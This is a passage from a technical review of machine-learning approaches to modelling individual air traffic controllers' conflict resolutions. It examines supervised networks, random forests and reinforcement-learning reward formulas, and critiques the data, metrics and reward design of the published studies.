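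The solver also leaves out coordination with neighbouring sectors. Controllers agree where and at what level an aircraft will cross from one sector to the next, and these agreements can rule out an otherwise attractive turn. Guleria's participants explained that they could return an aircraft to its route beyond their own sector if the next controller agreed. Fatigue is another gap, because a few hours of exercises cannot show how the same controller works at the end of a night shift.

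When level changes are not allowed during recording, a controller who would normally climb one of the aircraft has to turn it instead, and the program records this second choice as a preference. The 2022 trial allowed level changes, but the models built from it advised only on headings.

Tran and colleagues say their simplifications keep the learning problem manageable and the solver easy to adapt to other settings. Carvell and colleagues argue that such simplifications are a major reason why automated decision-making still seems distant after half a century of research. How much they matter for a personal model depends partly on its purpose. Simplified recordings can show whether a controller tends to direct one aircraft behind or in front of another, but they are weak evidence for the exact heading or timing that would suit that controller in live traffic. Before relying on the model's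 proposals, a developer would need to compare them with the controller's own instructions under real wind, radio conditions and workload.

### Recordings of live traffic

Operational recordings avoid many of these gaps because the pilots, wind and workload are real. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) uses a UK archive covering more than 20 million flights since 2016. The archive includes controllers' instructions, agreements between sectors, and aircraft positions recorded about every six seconds.

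Guleria points out that controllers move aircraft for many purposes, so it is hard to isolate the turns meant to resolve conflicts. A turn might instead avoid a storm or shorten a route. *A Catalogue of Deconfliction Actions Extracted from Historical ADS-B Data* collects probable conflict resolutions from the positions that aircraft broadcast. One way to test a probable resolution is to extend the aircraft's earlier course and check whether it would have led to a conflict. This test can miss precautions, since a controller may turn an aircraft even if it would have passed 7 miles from another.

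Voice recordings add the controller's spoken instructions to the position data. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* (2026) defines a controller's response time as the interval between identifying a conflict and issuing an instruction. The method extracts aircraft callsigns from transcripts of the radio traffic and matches them to flights in the position data. It then identifies changes of course that resolved conflicts and estimates how long the pilot took to carry out each instruction. The start of the controller's response is harder to find, because neither the radio nor the radar records when the controller notices a conflict.

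Data linking instructions to flights are also scarce outside the organisations that run air traffic control. *Analysis and Prediction of Pilot Response Time to Air Traffic Control Clearances* gives this as a reason for the lack of large studies, and uses a public 13-week Swedish dataset. To build a personal model, researchers would need records that identify the controller who gave each instruction. Even then, unless the same situations were deliberately repeated, they could not easily tell whether a controller was being inconsistent or adapting to circumstances.

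### Training exercises and digital twins

Training colleges already record many people solving the same problems. Pepper and colleagues obtained logs from NATS's college, where trainees had run each of 31 practice exercises 32 times. The trainees give instructions by voice to staff who play the pilots, so these recordings include communication that SectorX omits. They are well suited to comparing trainees, but they show how consistent one trainee is only if that trainee repeats an exercise.

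Researchers can replay such logs in a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a real system. Pepper and colleagues built one that covers the en-route airspace around London. Carvell and colleagues fed trainees' instructions from three examination exercises into it and compared the resulting flight paths with the originals. The average horizontal error was between 0.17 and 0.26 miles. They left out aircraft that had received instructions the twin did not support.

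Pepper and colleagues built the twin to develop and test software agents, but researchers could also use it to record one controller resolving the same real conflict several times under different conditions. It can start from real traffic and let a person control a sector, while a simulated pilot adds delays or even misunderstands an instruction. The wind that moves the aircraft can differ from the forecast the controller sees. Because the twin logs the full state of the traffic, researchers could also study the periods in which a controller waited.

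Outside researchers can now use *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's open-source version of the twin, although it leaves out proprietary components. NATS has also put the twin online for people applying to become controllers. Recordings of applicants would not show an experienced controller's habits, but if NATS recorded the same people from application through training, researchers could see how those habits form.

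## Predicting one controller's choices from examples

Supervised learning trains a program on examples, each pairing an input with a known answer. For a personal model, the input is the traffic situation when a controller gave an instruction, and the answer is the instruction. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers come close to the recorded ones. Developers then test the program on situations it has not trained on, comparing its predictions with what the controller did.

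Because training treats even a controller's poor turns as correct, a program can predict a person well and still propose an unsafe resolution.

### Building a solution space diagram

Van Rooijen and colleagues described each situation to their program with a solution space diagram. Drawing one takes five steps:

1. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 miles around the intruder. The controlled aircraft has to stay outside it.
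2. From the controlled aircraft, draw two straight lines that just touch the sides of the circle. They form a wedge. The pair will lose separation if the controlled aircraft's velocity relative to the intruder (its own velocity minus the intruder's) points into the wedge.
3. Shift the wedge by the intruder's velocity. It now covers the controlled aircraft's own velocities that lead to a conflict.
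4. Draw two circles around the controlled aircraft, one for its lowest speed and one for its highest, and discard everything outside the band between them. Each point in the band stands for one heading and one speed.
5. Add a wedge for every other nearby aircraft, and colour each wedge by the time to the closest point of approach: red for less than one minute, orange for one to two minutes and grey for longer.

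A green line shows the aircraft's current heading and speed, and a blue line shows the direction to the point where it should leave the sector.

In the crossing example from the first section, the northbound intruder is 53.8 miles from the eastbound aircraft, in a direction 42 degrees to the right of its track. The two touching lines lie 5.3 degrees either side of that direction, so the wedge runs from 36.7 to 47.3 degrees. The eastbound aircraft's relative velocity points 45 degrees to the right, inside the wedge. After the shift, the wedge blocks every heading from 16.7 degrees left to 4.6 degrees right at the present speed of 480 knots. To keep its heading, the aircraft has to slow to about 442 knots. The wedge is grey because the closest point of approach is 4.75 minutes away.

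A single diagram thus shows both the conflict and the possible ways to resolve it. Van Rooijen and colleagues also hoped that a controller would find a program easier to understand if both worked from the same diagram. But the diagram does not show the instructions a participant gave earlier, so the researchers suggested adding a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

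### From a picture to a prediction

Each saved diagram measured 128 by 128 pixels. The researchers rotated it so that the controlled aircraft always pointed upwards, so a conflict from the right looks the same whichever way the aircraft is heading. This reduces what the program has to learn, but it also hides habits tied to a fixed place, such as turning away from a sector boundary. They then cut off the lower half, since aircraft seldom turn by more than 90 degrees. Their drawing of the network shows an input of 64 by 32 pixels, so they apparently shrank the picture too, although their list of settings gives the original size.

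A convolutional neural network processes an image with small filters, here two by two pixels each. The program multiplies the pixel values by the filter's weights, adds up the results, moves the filter one pixel along and repeats. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right gives a large result at the edge of a coloured wedge and zero in an area of even colour. Later filters combine these results into larger shapes. Between filter stages, the program shrinks the image to save computing time.

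After three filter stages, 2,688 numbers remain. A layer of 1,024 units combines them, and a last layer produces one score for each possible answer. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

Suppose the network's scores for a heading change, a speed change and a direct routing are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. The error, or loss, is then measured by cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded answer. The loss is −ln(0.67), or about 0.4, if the participant changed the heading, and about 2.4 if the participant chose a direct routing. The program works through the examples in batches of 32 and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the average loss.

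The researchers trained three networks for each participant. One predicted the type of command (heading, speed or direct routing), and another predicted its direction (left or right, or faster or slower). The third predicted its size, in bands of up to 10 degrees, 10 to 45 degrees and more than 45 degrees for headings, and in two bands for speeds. An advisory is right only if all three predictions are right, and the separate scores do not show how often that happened. The networks were given the diagram of an aircraft that the participant had already decided to instruct, so they did not predict which aircraft the participant would choose or when.

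The researchers divided the examples from each participant's first three runs into five parts and trained five versions of each network, leaving out a different part each time. They kept the version that best predicted its left-out part and tested it on the fourth run. Since each of the two traffic scenarios appeared twice, the fourth run repeated one that the participant had already handled. The test therefore measured prediction in familiar traffic, which is easier than prediction in traffic new to both the network and the participant.

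### Scoring a model when one answer dominates

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is misleading when a participant nearly always does the same thing. If a participant gives 95 heading changes and five speed changes, a program that always predicts "heading" is 95 percent accurate but misses every speed change.

Van Rooijen and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead. For two possible answers, count one as positive and the other as negative. The coefficient is then

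(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

where TP and TN are the correctly predicted positives and negatives, FP is the number of negatives predicted as positive, and FN is the number of positives predicted as negative. A coefficient of 1 means that every prediction is correct, 0 means no relation between predictions and answers, and −1 means that every prediction is wrong.

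Counting headings as positive, compare the program that always predicts "heading" with one that sometimes predicts a speed change:

| | Always "heading" | Predicts both |
|---|---|---|
| Headings predicted correctly | 95 of 95 | 93 of 95 |
| Speed changes predicted correctly | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 96% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0 | 0.58 |

For the program that predicts both, the coefficient is (93 × 3 − 2 × 2) / √(95 × 95 × 5 × 5), which is 275/475, or about 0.58. For the other, the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero, so the coefficient is set to 0 by convention. The programs' accuracies differ by one percentage point, but their coefficients differ by about 0.58 because the first program found some of the rare choices and the other found none.

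### How well the networks predicted

The 12 participants were staff and students, none of them professional controllers. On the held-out run, the networks' average coefficients were 0.76 for direction, 0.52 for type and 0.64 for size. If a participant turned left and right equally often and the errors fell evenly on both, 0.76 would mean the network predicted 88 percent of directions correctly. The coefficients for type varied most between participants, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

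The networks scored above 0.95 on their own training examples in most cases, so they had partly memorised them. This is unsurprising, because the layer of 1,024 units alone has about 2.75 million weights, while the three training runs contained 30 planned conflicts. Changing which examples the researchers left out could move the score by more than 0.2, whereas training the networks for one participant 50 times gave scores with a standard deviation of less than 0.02. The choice of examples therefore mattered much more than chance in the training procedure, which suggests that more recordings would help.

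Networks predicted consistent participants better, with a correlation of 0.75 between consistency and average score. With only 12 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9. Van Rooijen and colleagues measured consistency differently from the studies that repeated one conflict. For type and direction, consistency was the share of a participant's commands that were of the most common kind. Someone who turned right in 90 of 100 cases had a consistency of 0.9, whatever the traffic. A participant who always turned right in one kind of conflict and left in another would have a consistency of only about 0.5, although a good model could predict that person perfectly. The correlation therefore shows that networks do better with people who favour one kind of command, but it is weaker evidence about people who respond the same way when a conflict recurs.

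In one of two comparisons testing whether the models were specific to each person, the researchers applied each participant's networks to everyone else's data. Participant 1's networks averaged 0.72 on that participant's own run and 0.37 on the others' runs. Five participants' networks did best overall on the person they came from, while some of the others predicted everyone about equally well.

The researchers also compared the personal models with group models trained on random samples of everyone's commands. Personal models scored 0.08 higher on average, a statistically significant difference. Participant 1's model scored 0.20 higher, but the models for participants 4 and 8 did no better or slightly worse than the group models. The researchers suggest that these two participants may have changed strategy in the last run.

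The group models were trained on no more examples than each personal model. This was a fair way to test whether people differ, which was the study's purpose. But a developer choosing between them would train the group model on everybody's recordings, about 12 times as many in this study. With that much data, it might have matched or outperformed the personal models. The participants also never saw advice from the networks, so the 0.08 gain in prediction doesn't show whether they would have preferred it.

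### Why MAHALO built its personal models without a network

MAHALO, the European project behind the 2022 trial of personalised advice, tried to use the same kind of network with professional controllers. Westin and colleagues gave it solution space diagrams as input and made its answers more detailed, with sixteen labels covering heading changes of up to 45 degrees either way, mostly in steps of 5 degrees. A resolution might fall under "aircraft A, 11 to 15 degrees right".

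The controllers had supplied too few recordings to train stable personal networks. Each controller's recordings covered 36 conflicts, an average of just over two per label. These conflicts came from only six scenarios, and a network can memorise six situations without learning how the controller would handle a seventh. The two group networks, trained on pooled recordings, had 45 and 81 resolutions per label and performed adequately.

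The trial used two of the same six scenarios, so the 34 personal models that the researchers derived from the repeats only had to reproduce solutions to conflicts their users had already solved. The models resemble Westin's earlier replays more than a program that can advise on new traffic. They are a reasonable substitute in a trial of whether controllers accept personal advice, because there the advice only has to match the user. But the trial could not show that a network can learn one controller's style from three hours of recordings.

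### Learning from measurements in a chain

A model needs less data when the traffic is described with a few measurements rather than thousands of pixels. Guleria, Tran and colleagues took this approach in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* (2021), training a separate model for each of two professional controllers, who had resolved 612 and 571 conflicts. They also objected that van Rooijen's networks predicted only the first command, whereas a controller has to plan the whole manoeuvre, including the return to the route.

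Their model made five predictions in order:

1. which aircraft the controller would turn
2. how far before the loss of separation the manoeuvre would start
3. the new heading
4. how far the aircraft would move sideways from its route
5. the waypoint where it would rejoin the route.

The choices of aircraft and waypoint are classifications because each has only a few options, while the other three are regressions because they predict a number. Each prediction became an input to the next, so the predicted heading could depend on the predicted starting point. This links the choices as a controller would, but an early mistake affects the predictions that follow.

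Each link was a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees. A tree makes a prediction by applying a series of tests to the measurements, such as whether the tracks cross at more than 60 degrees. Each tree was trained on a different random sample of the conflicts, and each test was chosen from a random selection of the measurements. Combining the trees' predictions reduces the influence of any one tree's mistakes.

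Guleria extended this work in the 2024 thesis, under the name behaviour cloning, which means supervised learning from an expert's demonstrations. Controllers A and B, the two who knew the Singapore airspace, kept their personal models. The other six had supplied only 30 to 120 conflicts each and resolved them in similar ways, so Guleria pooled their recordings in one group model. The tests held out a fifth of the conflicts at a time:

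| | Controller A, personal model | Controller B, personal model | Six controllers, group model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct aircraft | 94.6% | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Average error in starting distance | 4.3 miles | 3.5 miles | 5.3 miles |
| Average error in heading | 5.5° | 5.2° | 5.3° |
| Average error in sideways deviation | 1.2 miles | 1.6 miles | 1.8 miles |
| Correct waypoint | 93.9% | 99.2% | 77.1% |

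Although the heading errors are almost equal, the two personal models learned a good deal about the size of the turn, while the group model learned little beyond the average. A program that always guessed the average turn, in the right direction, would have missed by roughly 17 degrees for controller A and about 11 degrees for controller B. It would have missed by only about 5 degrees for the other six controllers, because their turns were more uniform.

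The group model was weakest at choosing waypoints, partly because its controllers disagreed. At one crossing, two controllers usually sent aircraft back to their route at the waypoint PEKLA, while another chose between PEKLA and KILOT. When controllers choose differently in the same situation, a model without the controller's identity as an input can only predict the most common choice.

### Inputs that reveal the answer

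The high accuracy in predicting which aircraft a controller would turn warrants more caution. Controller A turned the aircraft farther from the crossing in 432 of 612 conflicts, so always guessing "farther" would have been right 71 percent of the time, and always guessing "nearer" for controller B would have been right 57 percent of the time. Accuracies of 93 to 95 percent look like a large improvement over these baselines.

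However, the inputs appear to contain the answer. Guleria represents the controller's choice as the nearer or the farther aircraft. The inputs include the turned aircraft's distance to the crossing and the other aircraft's distance, both measured when the manoeuvre began, so a model need only compare the two to identify the choice. Most errors occurred when both aircraft were about equally far away, which fits this explanation. An advisory tool could not label the distances this way, because it would have to decide before the controller turned either aircraft.

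A similar problem probably explains why the two publications report such different errors. In 2021, Guleria and colleagues reported average errors of only 0.38 and 0.52 miles in the starting distance, about a tenth of those in the thesis. Their inputs included the distance from the crossing to the start of the manoeuvre, which is nearly the quantity they were predicting. Guleria left that measurement out of the thesis's model for the starting distance. The thesis's larger errors are more believable, and they are still modest, since 4.3 miles is about half a minute of flight at 480 knots.

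Some of the thesis's other inputs also depend on what the controller did. The models for the starting distance and the heading use the direction of the other aircraft, measured from the point where the turned aircraft later headed back to its route, which does not exist until someone has planned the manoeuvre. The results show that each controller's manoeuvres follow a regular pattern, but they probably overstate how well a tool could predict them in advance. A developer could check this by retraining the models with measurements calculated from both aircraft's positions before any instruction.

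All the conflicts also came from the same five crossings with varied timing, so a randomly chosen test conflict usually closely resembled some in the training data. Guleria and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in 2021. A stricter test would leave every conflict at one crossing out of the training data, then have the model predict how the controller would handle those conflicts.

Guleria compared complete paths as well as single choices, using the Fréchet distance. If two people walk along two paths, joined by a lead and free to change speed but not to walk backwards, the Fréchet distance is the shortest lead that lets them both finish. By this measure, the predicted paths were closer to the controllers' own than paths that minimised manoeuvre time. The models therefore conformed to controllers better than an optimised model did, but this does not show that they were personal, because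 Guleria did not report how close controller A's predicted paths came to controller B's real ones.

The chain alone does not guarantee separation. When a predicted path would have lost separation, Guleria's program moved the turning point outwards in half-mile steps until the path was safe. The final advice therefore combines the controller's habits with a fixed rule, and advice that needed many steps will look less like the controller's own work.

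### Predicting an exact heading

In a master's thesis at Delft, *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, Kloosterman (2022) returned to solution space diagrams but rejected the broad size bands. A controller who receives the advice "left, 10 to 45 degrees" still has to find a safe heading within that range. In the crossing example, the range includes left turns of 10 to 16 degrees, which would leave the aircraft in conflict. Kloosterman's network instead used regression to predict a single heading and speed.

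Kloosterman's thesis models the choices of a conflict-solving algorithm instead of human controllers, because pandemic restrictions and the amount of data required ruled out recording people. The algorithm treats other aircraft as if they repelled the controlled one. Kloosterman used two settings to represent two controllers. The "reactive" one acted 2.5 minutes before the loss of separation and aimed for 10 miles between aircraft. The "proactive" one acted 5 minutes before and aimed for 7.5 miles, which led to gentler turns. Each supplied about 10,000 conflicts, which would take more than 400 hours to record from one person in SectorX.

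With so much data, Kloosterman could test the network's design step by step. Larger filters and a different training method narrowed the range containing the middle half of the heading errors from 7.8 degrees to 3.9 in the reactive setting, and from 5.6 to 2.9 in the proactive setting. Enlarging the useful part of the diagram helped slightly, but using more than three colours to show the time to a loss of separation made little difference. A rectangular version of the diagram predicted about as well as the enlarged circular one, but Kloosterman kept the circle because controllers would find it easier to read.

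The networks performed badly when the traffic changed. When Kloosterman reversed the controlled aircraft's route and kept the algorithm's settings the same, the same ranges widened to 10.7 and 5.9 degrees. The simulated controllers had not changed their strategy, so the networks must have learned it partly as responses to particular traffic patterns. A personal model trained in one sector might also need new recordings when its user moves to another sector or the routes change.

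Regression also has a weakness that the algorithm's regular behaviour largely hides. Kloosterman trained the networks to minimise the squared error, which is lowest when they predict the average of the recorded answers. Suppose a controller resolves the crossing conflict by turning the eastbound aircraft 10 degrees right half the time and 20 degrees left the other half. Both turns are safe, but their average, 5 degrees left, would bring the aircraft within half a mile of each other. The real controllers in the repeat studies often split their choices like this. A classifier avoids the problem by choosing one of the recorded options, so a developer could use one to decide between left and right, and use regression only for the size of the turn.

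### Adapting a group model to one person

Based on these studies, a developer must choose between plentiful recordings of many controllers and scarce recordings of one. Guleria proposes combining them by training a general model on all available controllers and then fine-tuning it, which means continuing the training with one person's recordings. Recommendation services work similarly, Guleria notes, starting from what most users like and adjusting to each user. Guleria did not test this approach on air traffic conflicts.

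The general model would learn what controllers have in common, such as how to recognise a conflict in a diagram and which turns are plausible. The personal recordings would only be needed to learn how one controller differs from the others. In a network like van Rooijen's, a developer could keep the filters and retrain just the last layer. For three possible answers, that layer has about 3,000 weights, compared with millions in the layer before it. That is still a lot to adjust with 36 recordings, so the developer would also have to limit how much each weight could change.

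The advice can start close to the group's habits and become more personal as evidence about one controller accumulates. Suppose controllers as a group turn an aircraft right in 60 percent of conflicts of a certain kind, and one controller has done so in five of six cases. Six cases are too few to trust on their own, so the developer might give the group's figure the weight of ten cases. The estimated chance that this controller will turn an aircraft right is then (0.60 × 10 + 5) / (10 + 6), or 69 percent. If the controller later reaches 50 right turns in 60 cases, the estimate rises to (6 + 50) / (10 + 60), or 80 percent.

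The more controllers differ from one another, the less weight the group should get, because its choices are a poorer guide to any one controller's. The weight could also differ between types of choice, because a controller may be unusual in whether they send aircraft behind or in front but typical in how far they turn them. An adapted model could stay close to the group's for participants like van Rooijen's 4 and 8, whose personal models brought no benefit, but it would need to move a long way from it for someone like participant 1. A developer could measure how many recordings that takes by adding them a few at a time and testing each version on conflicts from traffic the controller has not yet handled.

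## Reinforcement learning guided by a controller's resolutions

A supervised network learns from recorded answers, so its training provides no information about turns the controller never made, such as whether they would be safe. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out its own actions and receives a score for each, either a reward for a good result or a penalty for a bad one. Over many attempts, training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action, to improve the scores. The developer has to write a formula that can score any answer, but does not need to know the right answer to every conflict.

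An agent can develop a style without data from a controller. Pham, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Conflict Resolution in Dense Traffic Scenarios*, trained one with a reward for resolutions that stayed close to the original point of conflict. It resolved about 99 percent of conflicts when two aircraft were present and manoeuvres went exactly as planned, and about 81 percent with 15 aircraft and the largest random deviations from the planned manoeuvre. In the published examples, it always turned the ownship right, which a controller who prefers left turns would have found odd. The researchers thought this was partly because left and right turns were equally good, so the reward did not encourage further searching once the agent had found a turn that worked.

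Tran and colleagues, from the same group, added one controller's preferences to the score. Their agent learned from the turning points the controller had chosen in the interactive conflict solver.

### Twenty numbers in, one turning point out

The agent receives a description of the conflict, called the state. It contains five numbers for each of the four other aircraft:

- the ownship's x and y coordinates at the closest point of approach
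- the distance between the two aircraft at that moment
- the x and y components of the direction from the ownship to the other aircraft.

If the eastbound aircraft in the crossing example from the first section is the ownship, and positions are measured from where it starts, the northbound intruder contributes the values 38, 0, 2.8, 0.71 and 0.71. These mean that the ownship will have flown 38 miles along its track and the intruder will be 2.8 miles to its north-east.

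These five numbers describe what will happen if nobody acts. Because all the aircraft fly at the same speed, the numbers are usually also enough to work out the intruder's track from the ownship's. If speeds differed, intruders on different tracks could produce the same five numbers, and the agent could not tell them apart even if they required different turns.

The agent chooses two coordinates for the turning point. Tran and colleagues trained it with deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm that uses two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor takes the 20 numbers and produces the coordinates. The critic takes the 20 numbers and the coordinates, and estimates the penalty for turning there. Each network has three hidden layers of 300 units. "Deterministic" means that a trained agent always gives the same answer to the same conflict, which Pham and colleagues consider important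 in air traffic control.

Training repeats four steps:

1. The actor proposes a turning point for one of the training conflicts.
2. The program works out the new path and calculates the actual penalty.
3. The program adjusts the critic's weights to bring its estimates closer to the actual penalties, using batches of 32 attempts.
4. The critic's estimates show which way to move the turning point to lower the penalty, and the program adjusts the actor's weights to shift its proposals in that direction.

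The agent gets up to 20 attempts at each conflict, but moves on once the penalty falls below 100. Its scores settled after about 2,000 iterations. The trained agent takes about 0.03 seconds per conflict, which is fast enough for an advisory tool.

Each turning point receives its full score at once, so the agent does not have to learn to give up some reward now for more later, as it does in the many uses of reinforcement learning where an action's consequences are delayed. This makes the task similar to supervised learning, except that the program can also score turning points the controller never chose. These extra attempts teach the agent about separation, but the only evidence about the controller is one turning point from each of the 400 training conflicts, while the actor alone has about 187,500 weights.

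### Checking the penalty formula

Tran and colleagues print the penalty as

P = 1,000 × Σ [e^(min(1, d/5) − 1) − 1] + 1.5 × D

The sum runs over the other aircraft, d is each one's distance from the ownship at their closest point of approach on the new path, and 5 is the required separation in nautical miles. D is the distance between the agent's turning point and the controller's. The first term is meant to penalise lost separation, and the second to penalise differences from the controller.

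According to Tran and colleagues, the first term vanishes when a manoeuvre is safe, and an unsafe manoeuvre costs at least 1,000. With one intruder, the first term takes these values:

| Manoeuvre | Distance at the closest point of approach | Exponent | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7.5 miles | 0 | 0 |
| Slight loss of separation | 4.9 miles | −0.02 | −20 |
| Severe loss of separation | 1.0 mile | −0.80 | −551 |

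The first statement is correct, but the second does not match the formula. A loss of separation makes the first term negative, which lowers the penalty and so rewards the agent for losing separation. The size is also wrong, because even a direct hit gives only 1,000 × (e^(−1) − 1), or −632, so a conflict with one intruder never reaches a magnitude of 1,000. Treating the whole formula as a reward would not fix the problem, because the second term would then reward the agent for moving away from the controller's turning point.

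For the earlier agent, Pham and colleagues used almost the same expression as a reward, where a negative value for lost separation is correct. Tran and colleagues may have made the mistake by reusing it in a penalty without changing the sign.

The researchers' software probably did not use the formula as printed. An agent trained on that formula could improve its score by aiming at the intruder, but in the published examples the agent's turning points are close to the controller's. The penalties also started above 1,000 in training. By the researchers' own conversion between penalty and distance, the printed formula could produce such values only if the agent's turning point were about 100 miles from the controller's. The software may have applied a penalty of 1,000 or more for every loss of separation, as the text says, but the paper gives no formula that would do this.

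### When a familiar mistake scores better than a safe alternative

The simplest correction is to reverse the sign of the first term, so that losing separation raises the penalty. A more general problem is that the penalty rises gradually from zero as the distance falls below 5 miles, so a narrow loss of separation adds very little to it. A proposal can offset that small amount in the second term by resembling the controller's resolution.

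Suppose the controller resolves the crossing conflict with a turning point 40 miles ahead and 7 miles to the right. Tran and colleagues equate a penalty of 100 with about 10 nautical miles between turning points, so each mile costs about 10. With the sign corrected, four possible proposals would score as follows:

| Turning point | Distance at the closest point of approach | Penalty for separation | Penalty for differing from the controller | Total |
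|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 miles ahead, 7 right (the controller's own) | 7.5 miles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 miles ahead, 7 right | 7.5 miles | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 40 miles ahead, 3.1 right | 4.9 miles | 19 | 39 | 58 |
| 40 miles ahead, 3 left | 0.8 miles | 567 | 100 | 667 |

The turn to 3.1 miles right loses separation but scores much better than the turning point 20 miles ahead, which passes behind the intruder with the same margin as the controller's solution. A penalty of 58 is also low enough that the agent stops attempting that conflict.

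A perfect agent would avoid this problem by choosing the controller's own turning point, which is safe and incurs no penalty. But a trained agent always misses that point by some distance, and the formula determines which misses it learns to avoid. A larger weight on separation would help with the case at 4.9 miles, but the problem would return at 4.99 miles. The penalty starts from zero at the 5-mile limit, so no weight is large enough for every case.

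A fixed penalty for any loss of separation solves this. If it were 1,000, the turn to 3.1 miles right would have a total penalty of at least 1,039, more than any safe turning point within 100 miles of the controller's. But a fixed penalty does not indicate which way the agent should move to become safe. A developer could combine it with the smooth penalty, and have the program check every proposal for separation before a controller sees it.

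Recording the parts of the score separately also helps. Hermans (2021) did this in a Delft master's thesis, *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, with an agent that lost 100 points for any loss of separation. The agent sometimes predicted a positive score for separation, although that part of the score could only be zero or negative. Hermans would probably have missed the error if the agent had predicted only a total. Such checks are valuable because reinforcement learning is promising for this work but usually operates as a black box, as Hamm (2026) notes in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*.

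### How close the proposals came to the controller's

Tran and colleagues trained the agent on 400 of the controller's 500 conflicts, chosen at random, and tested it on the other 100. More than 65 percent of its proposals received a penalty below 100, which the researchers take as evidence that it had learned the controller's preference.

Whether 10 miles is close depends on the direction. Take the controller's turning point in the crossing example and move it by 10 miles:

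| Move | New first turn (originally 10° right) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miles closer along the track | 13° right | Passes behind by 7.9 miles and turns back just over a minute earlier |
| 10 miles further right | 23° right | Adds 6.9 miles to the flight instead of 1.2 |
| 10 miles to the left | 4° left | Passes within 0.8 miles of the intruder |

A controller might hardly notice the first change, but would see the second as a much bigger turn than necessary and the third as dangerous. The distance between turning points is therefore a poor measure of style. A better measure would compare which way the ownship turns, whether it passes behind or in front of the other aircraft, and by how much.

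The result is still far better than chance. If the airspace had the 50-mile radius that Pham and colleagues used, a circle with a 10-mile radius would cover 4 percent of it. But a simple rule, such as always turning right and placing the turning point at the controller's average distance, might also do well, and Tran and colleagues did not test one. They write that the controller's resolutions improved the agent's performance, but their results do not include an agent trained without those resolutions.

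They also do not report how many of the 100 proposals kept the aircraft safely apart. If every loss of separation did carry a penalty of 1,000, all the proposals that scored below 100 were safe. But if only the sign is corrected, a proposal could let the aircraft pass as close as about 4.5 miles apart and still score below 100.

The controller never rated the proposals, so the experiment measures how closely they resembled the controller's own resolutions, not whether the controller would have accepted them. A controller might reject a turning point 3 miles from their own because it looked too tight, and accept one 20 miles away because it followed the same plan. No conflicts were repeated, so it is also unclear how much the controller's own answers to the same conflict would have varied. If they typically differed by 8 miles, an agent that came within 10 would be doing about as well as possible.

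In their later trial of personalised advice, Westin and colleagues describe this agent as approaching conformance "on a group level". That label does not fit the experiment, because all the resolutions came from one controller. The agent is personal in how it was trained, although nobody tested whether it matched this controller better than other controllers. Reinforcement learning alone does not make a model personal, since Westin and colleagues also used it for their optimised model, whose reward covered only separation and deviation from the flight path.

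### Learning a strategy instead of a point

Tran and colleagues shaped the agent's reward by adding a term that compares each proposal with a recorded turning point, so the agent can only train on conflicts the controller has already solved. An alternative is to identify the controller's strategy first and then reward the agent for following it, which also works in conflicts without a recorded solution.

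Regtuit, Borst and colleagues (2018) took this approach in *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning*. They had operators demonstrate how they resolve conflicts, and used machine learning to identify the strategies. According to Hermans, they used k-means clustering, which sorts examples into a chosen number of groups. It assigns each example to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the groups stop changing. One group might contain resolutions in which an aircraft passes well behind the other, and another might contain those in which it passes just in front.

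The agent then learned to follow these strategies by Q-learning. This method keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from each action in each state. After every action, it updates the estimate:

new Q = old Q + α × (r + γ × best next Q − old Q)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Suppose the current estimate for a 10-degree right turn is 20. The agent makes the turn, loses 5 points for giving an instruction, and reaches a state where the best action has an estimate of 40. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5, the new estimate for the turn is 20 + 0.5 × (−5 + 39.6 − 20), or 27.3. After enough updates, the agent can choose the action with the highest Q, even if its benefit only appears several steps later.

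Regtuit and colleagues found that the agent could apply a strategy to conflicts similar but not identical to the demonstrated ones. This is an advantage over copying turning points, but it depends on describing the strategies well. If the description leaves out whether an aircraft passes behind or in front, clustering cannot find a controller's preference between the two. If a controller chooses differently each time, the resolutions may not form clear groups. Regtuit and colleagues left acceptance and realistic traffic to later work.

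Hermans tested two other ways to give an agent a style, using a conflict-solving algorithm and preset preferences instead of human controllers. One was to reward a specific habit, which needs almost no data if the developer already knows the habit. In a right-angle conflict with a faster aircraft, the shortest path was to pass behind it, but a 40-point bonus for passing in front changed the agent's choice. The bonus has to be large enough to change the choice but not so large that the agent accepts long detours. Hermans found that the bonus far outweighed the reward for a short path, but it could not by itself offset the 100-point penalty for losing separation.

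The agent had more difficulty learning the same habit across six conflicts in which aircraft came from both sides. Its training remained unstable when it could turn only 5 or 10 degrees at a time. With turns of 15 or 30 degrees, it learned to avoid more conflicts and passed in front more often.

Hermans's other method combined demonstrations with further practice. The agent first trained on 458 steps from the algorithm's solutions to three conflicts, with a rule that kept the demonstrated action's Q-value at least 15 points above the others. In one conflict, it learned to copy the algorithm's six 5-degree turns. After practising on its own, it changed the solution to two 10-degree turns and one 5-degree turn. Its score rose to 60.5, compared with 47.8 for the demonstration.

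This was an improvement by the stated objectives, since it took three instructions instead of six. But if a controller had supplied the demonstration, the agent would have moved away from that person's style. Practice makes an agent better at whatever its reward measures, so a personal model will keep its user's habits only if the reward favours them or there is a limit on how far practice can change the agent.

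### Inferring what the controller wants

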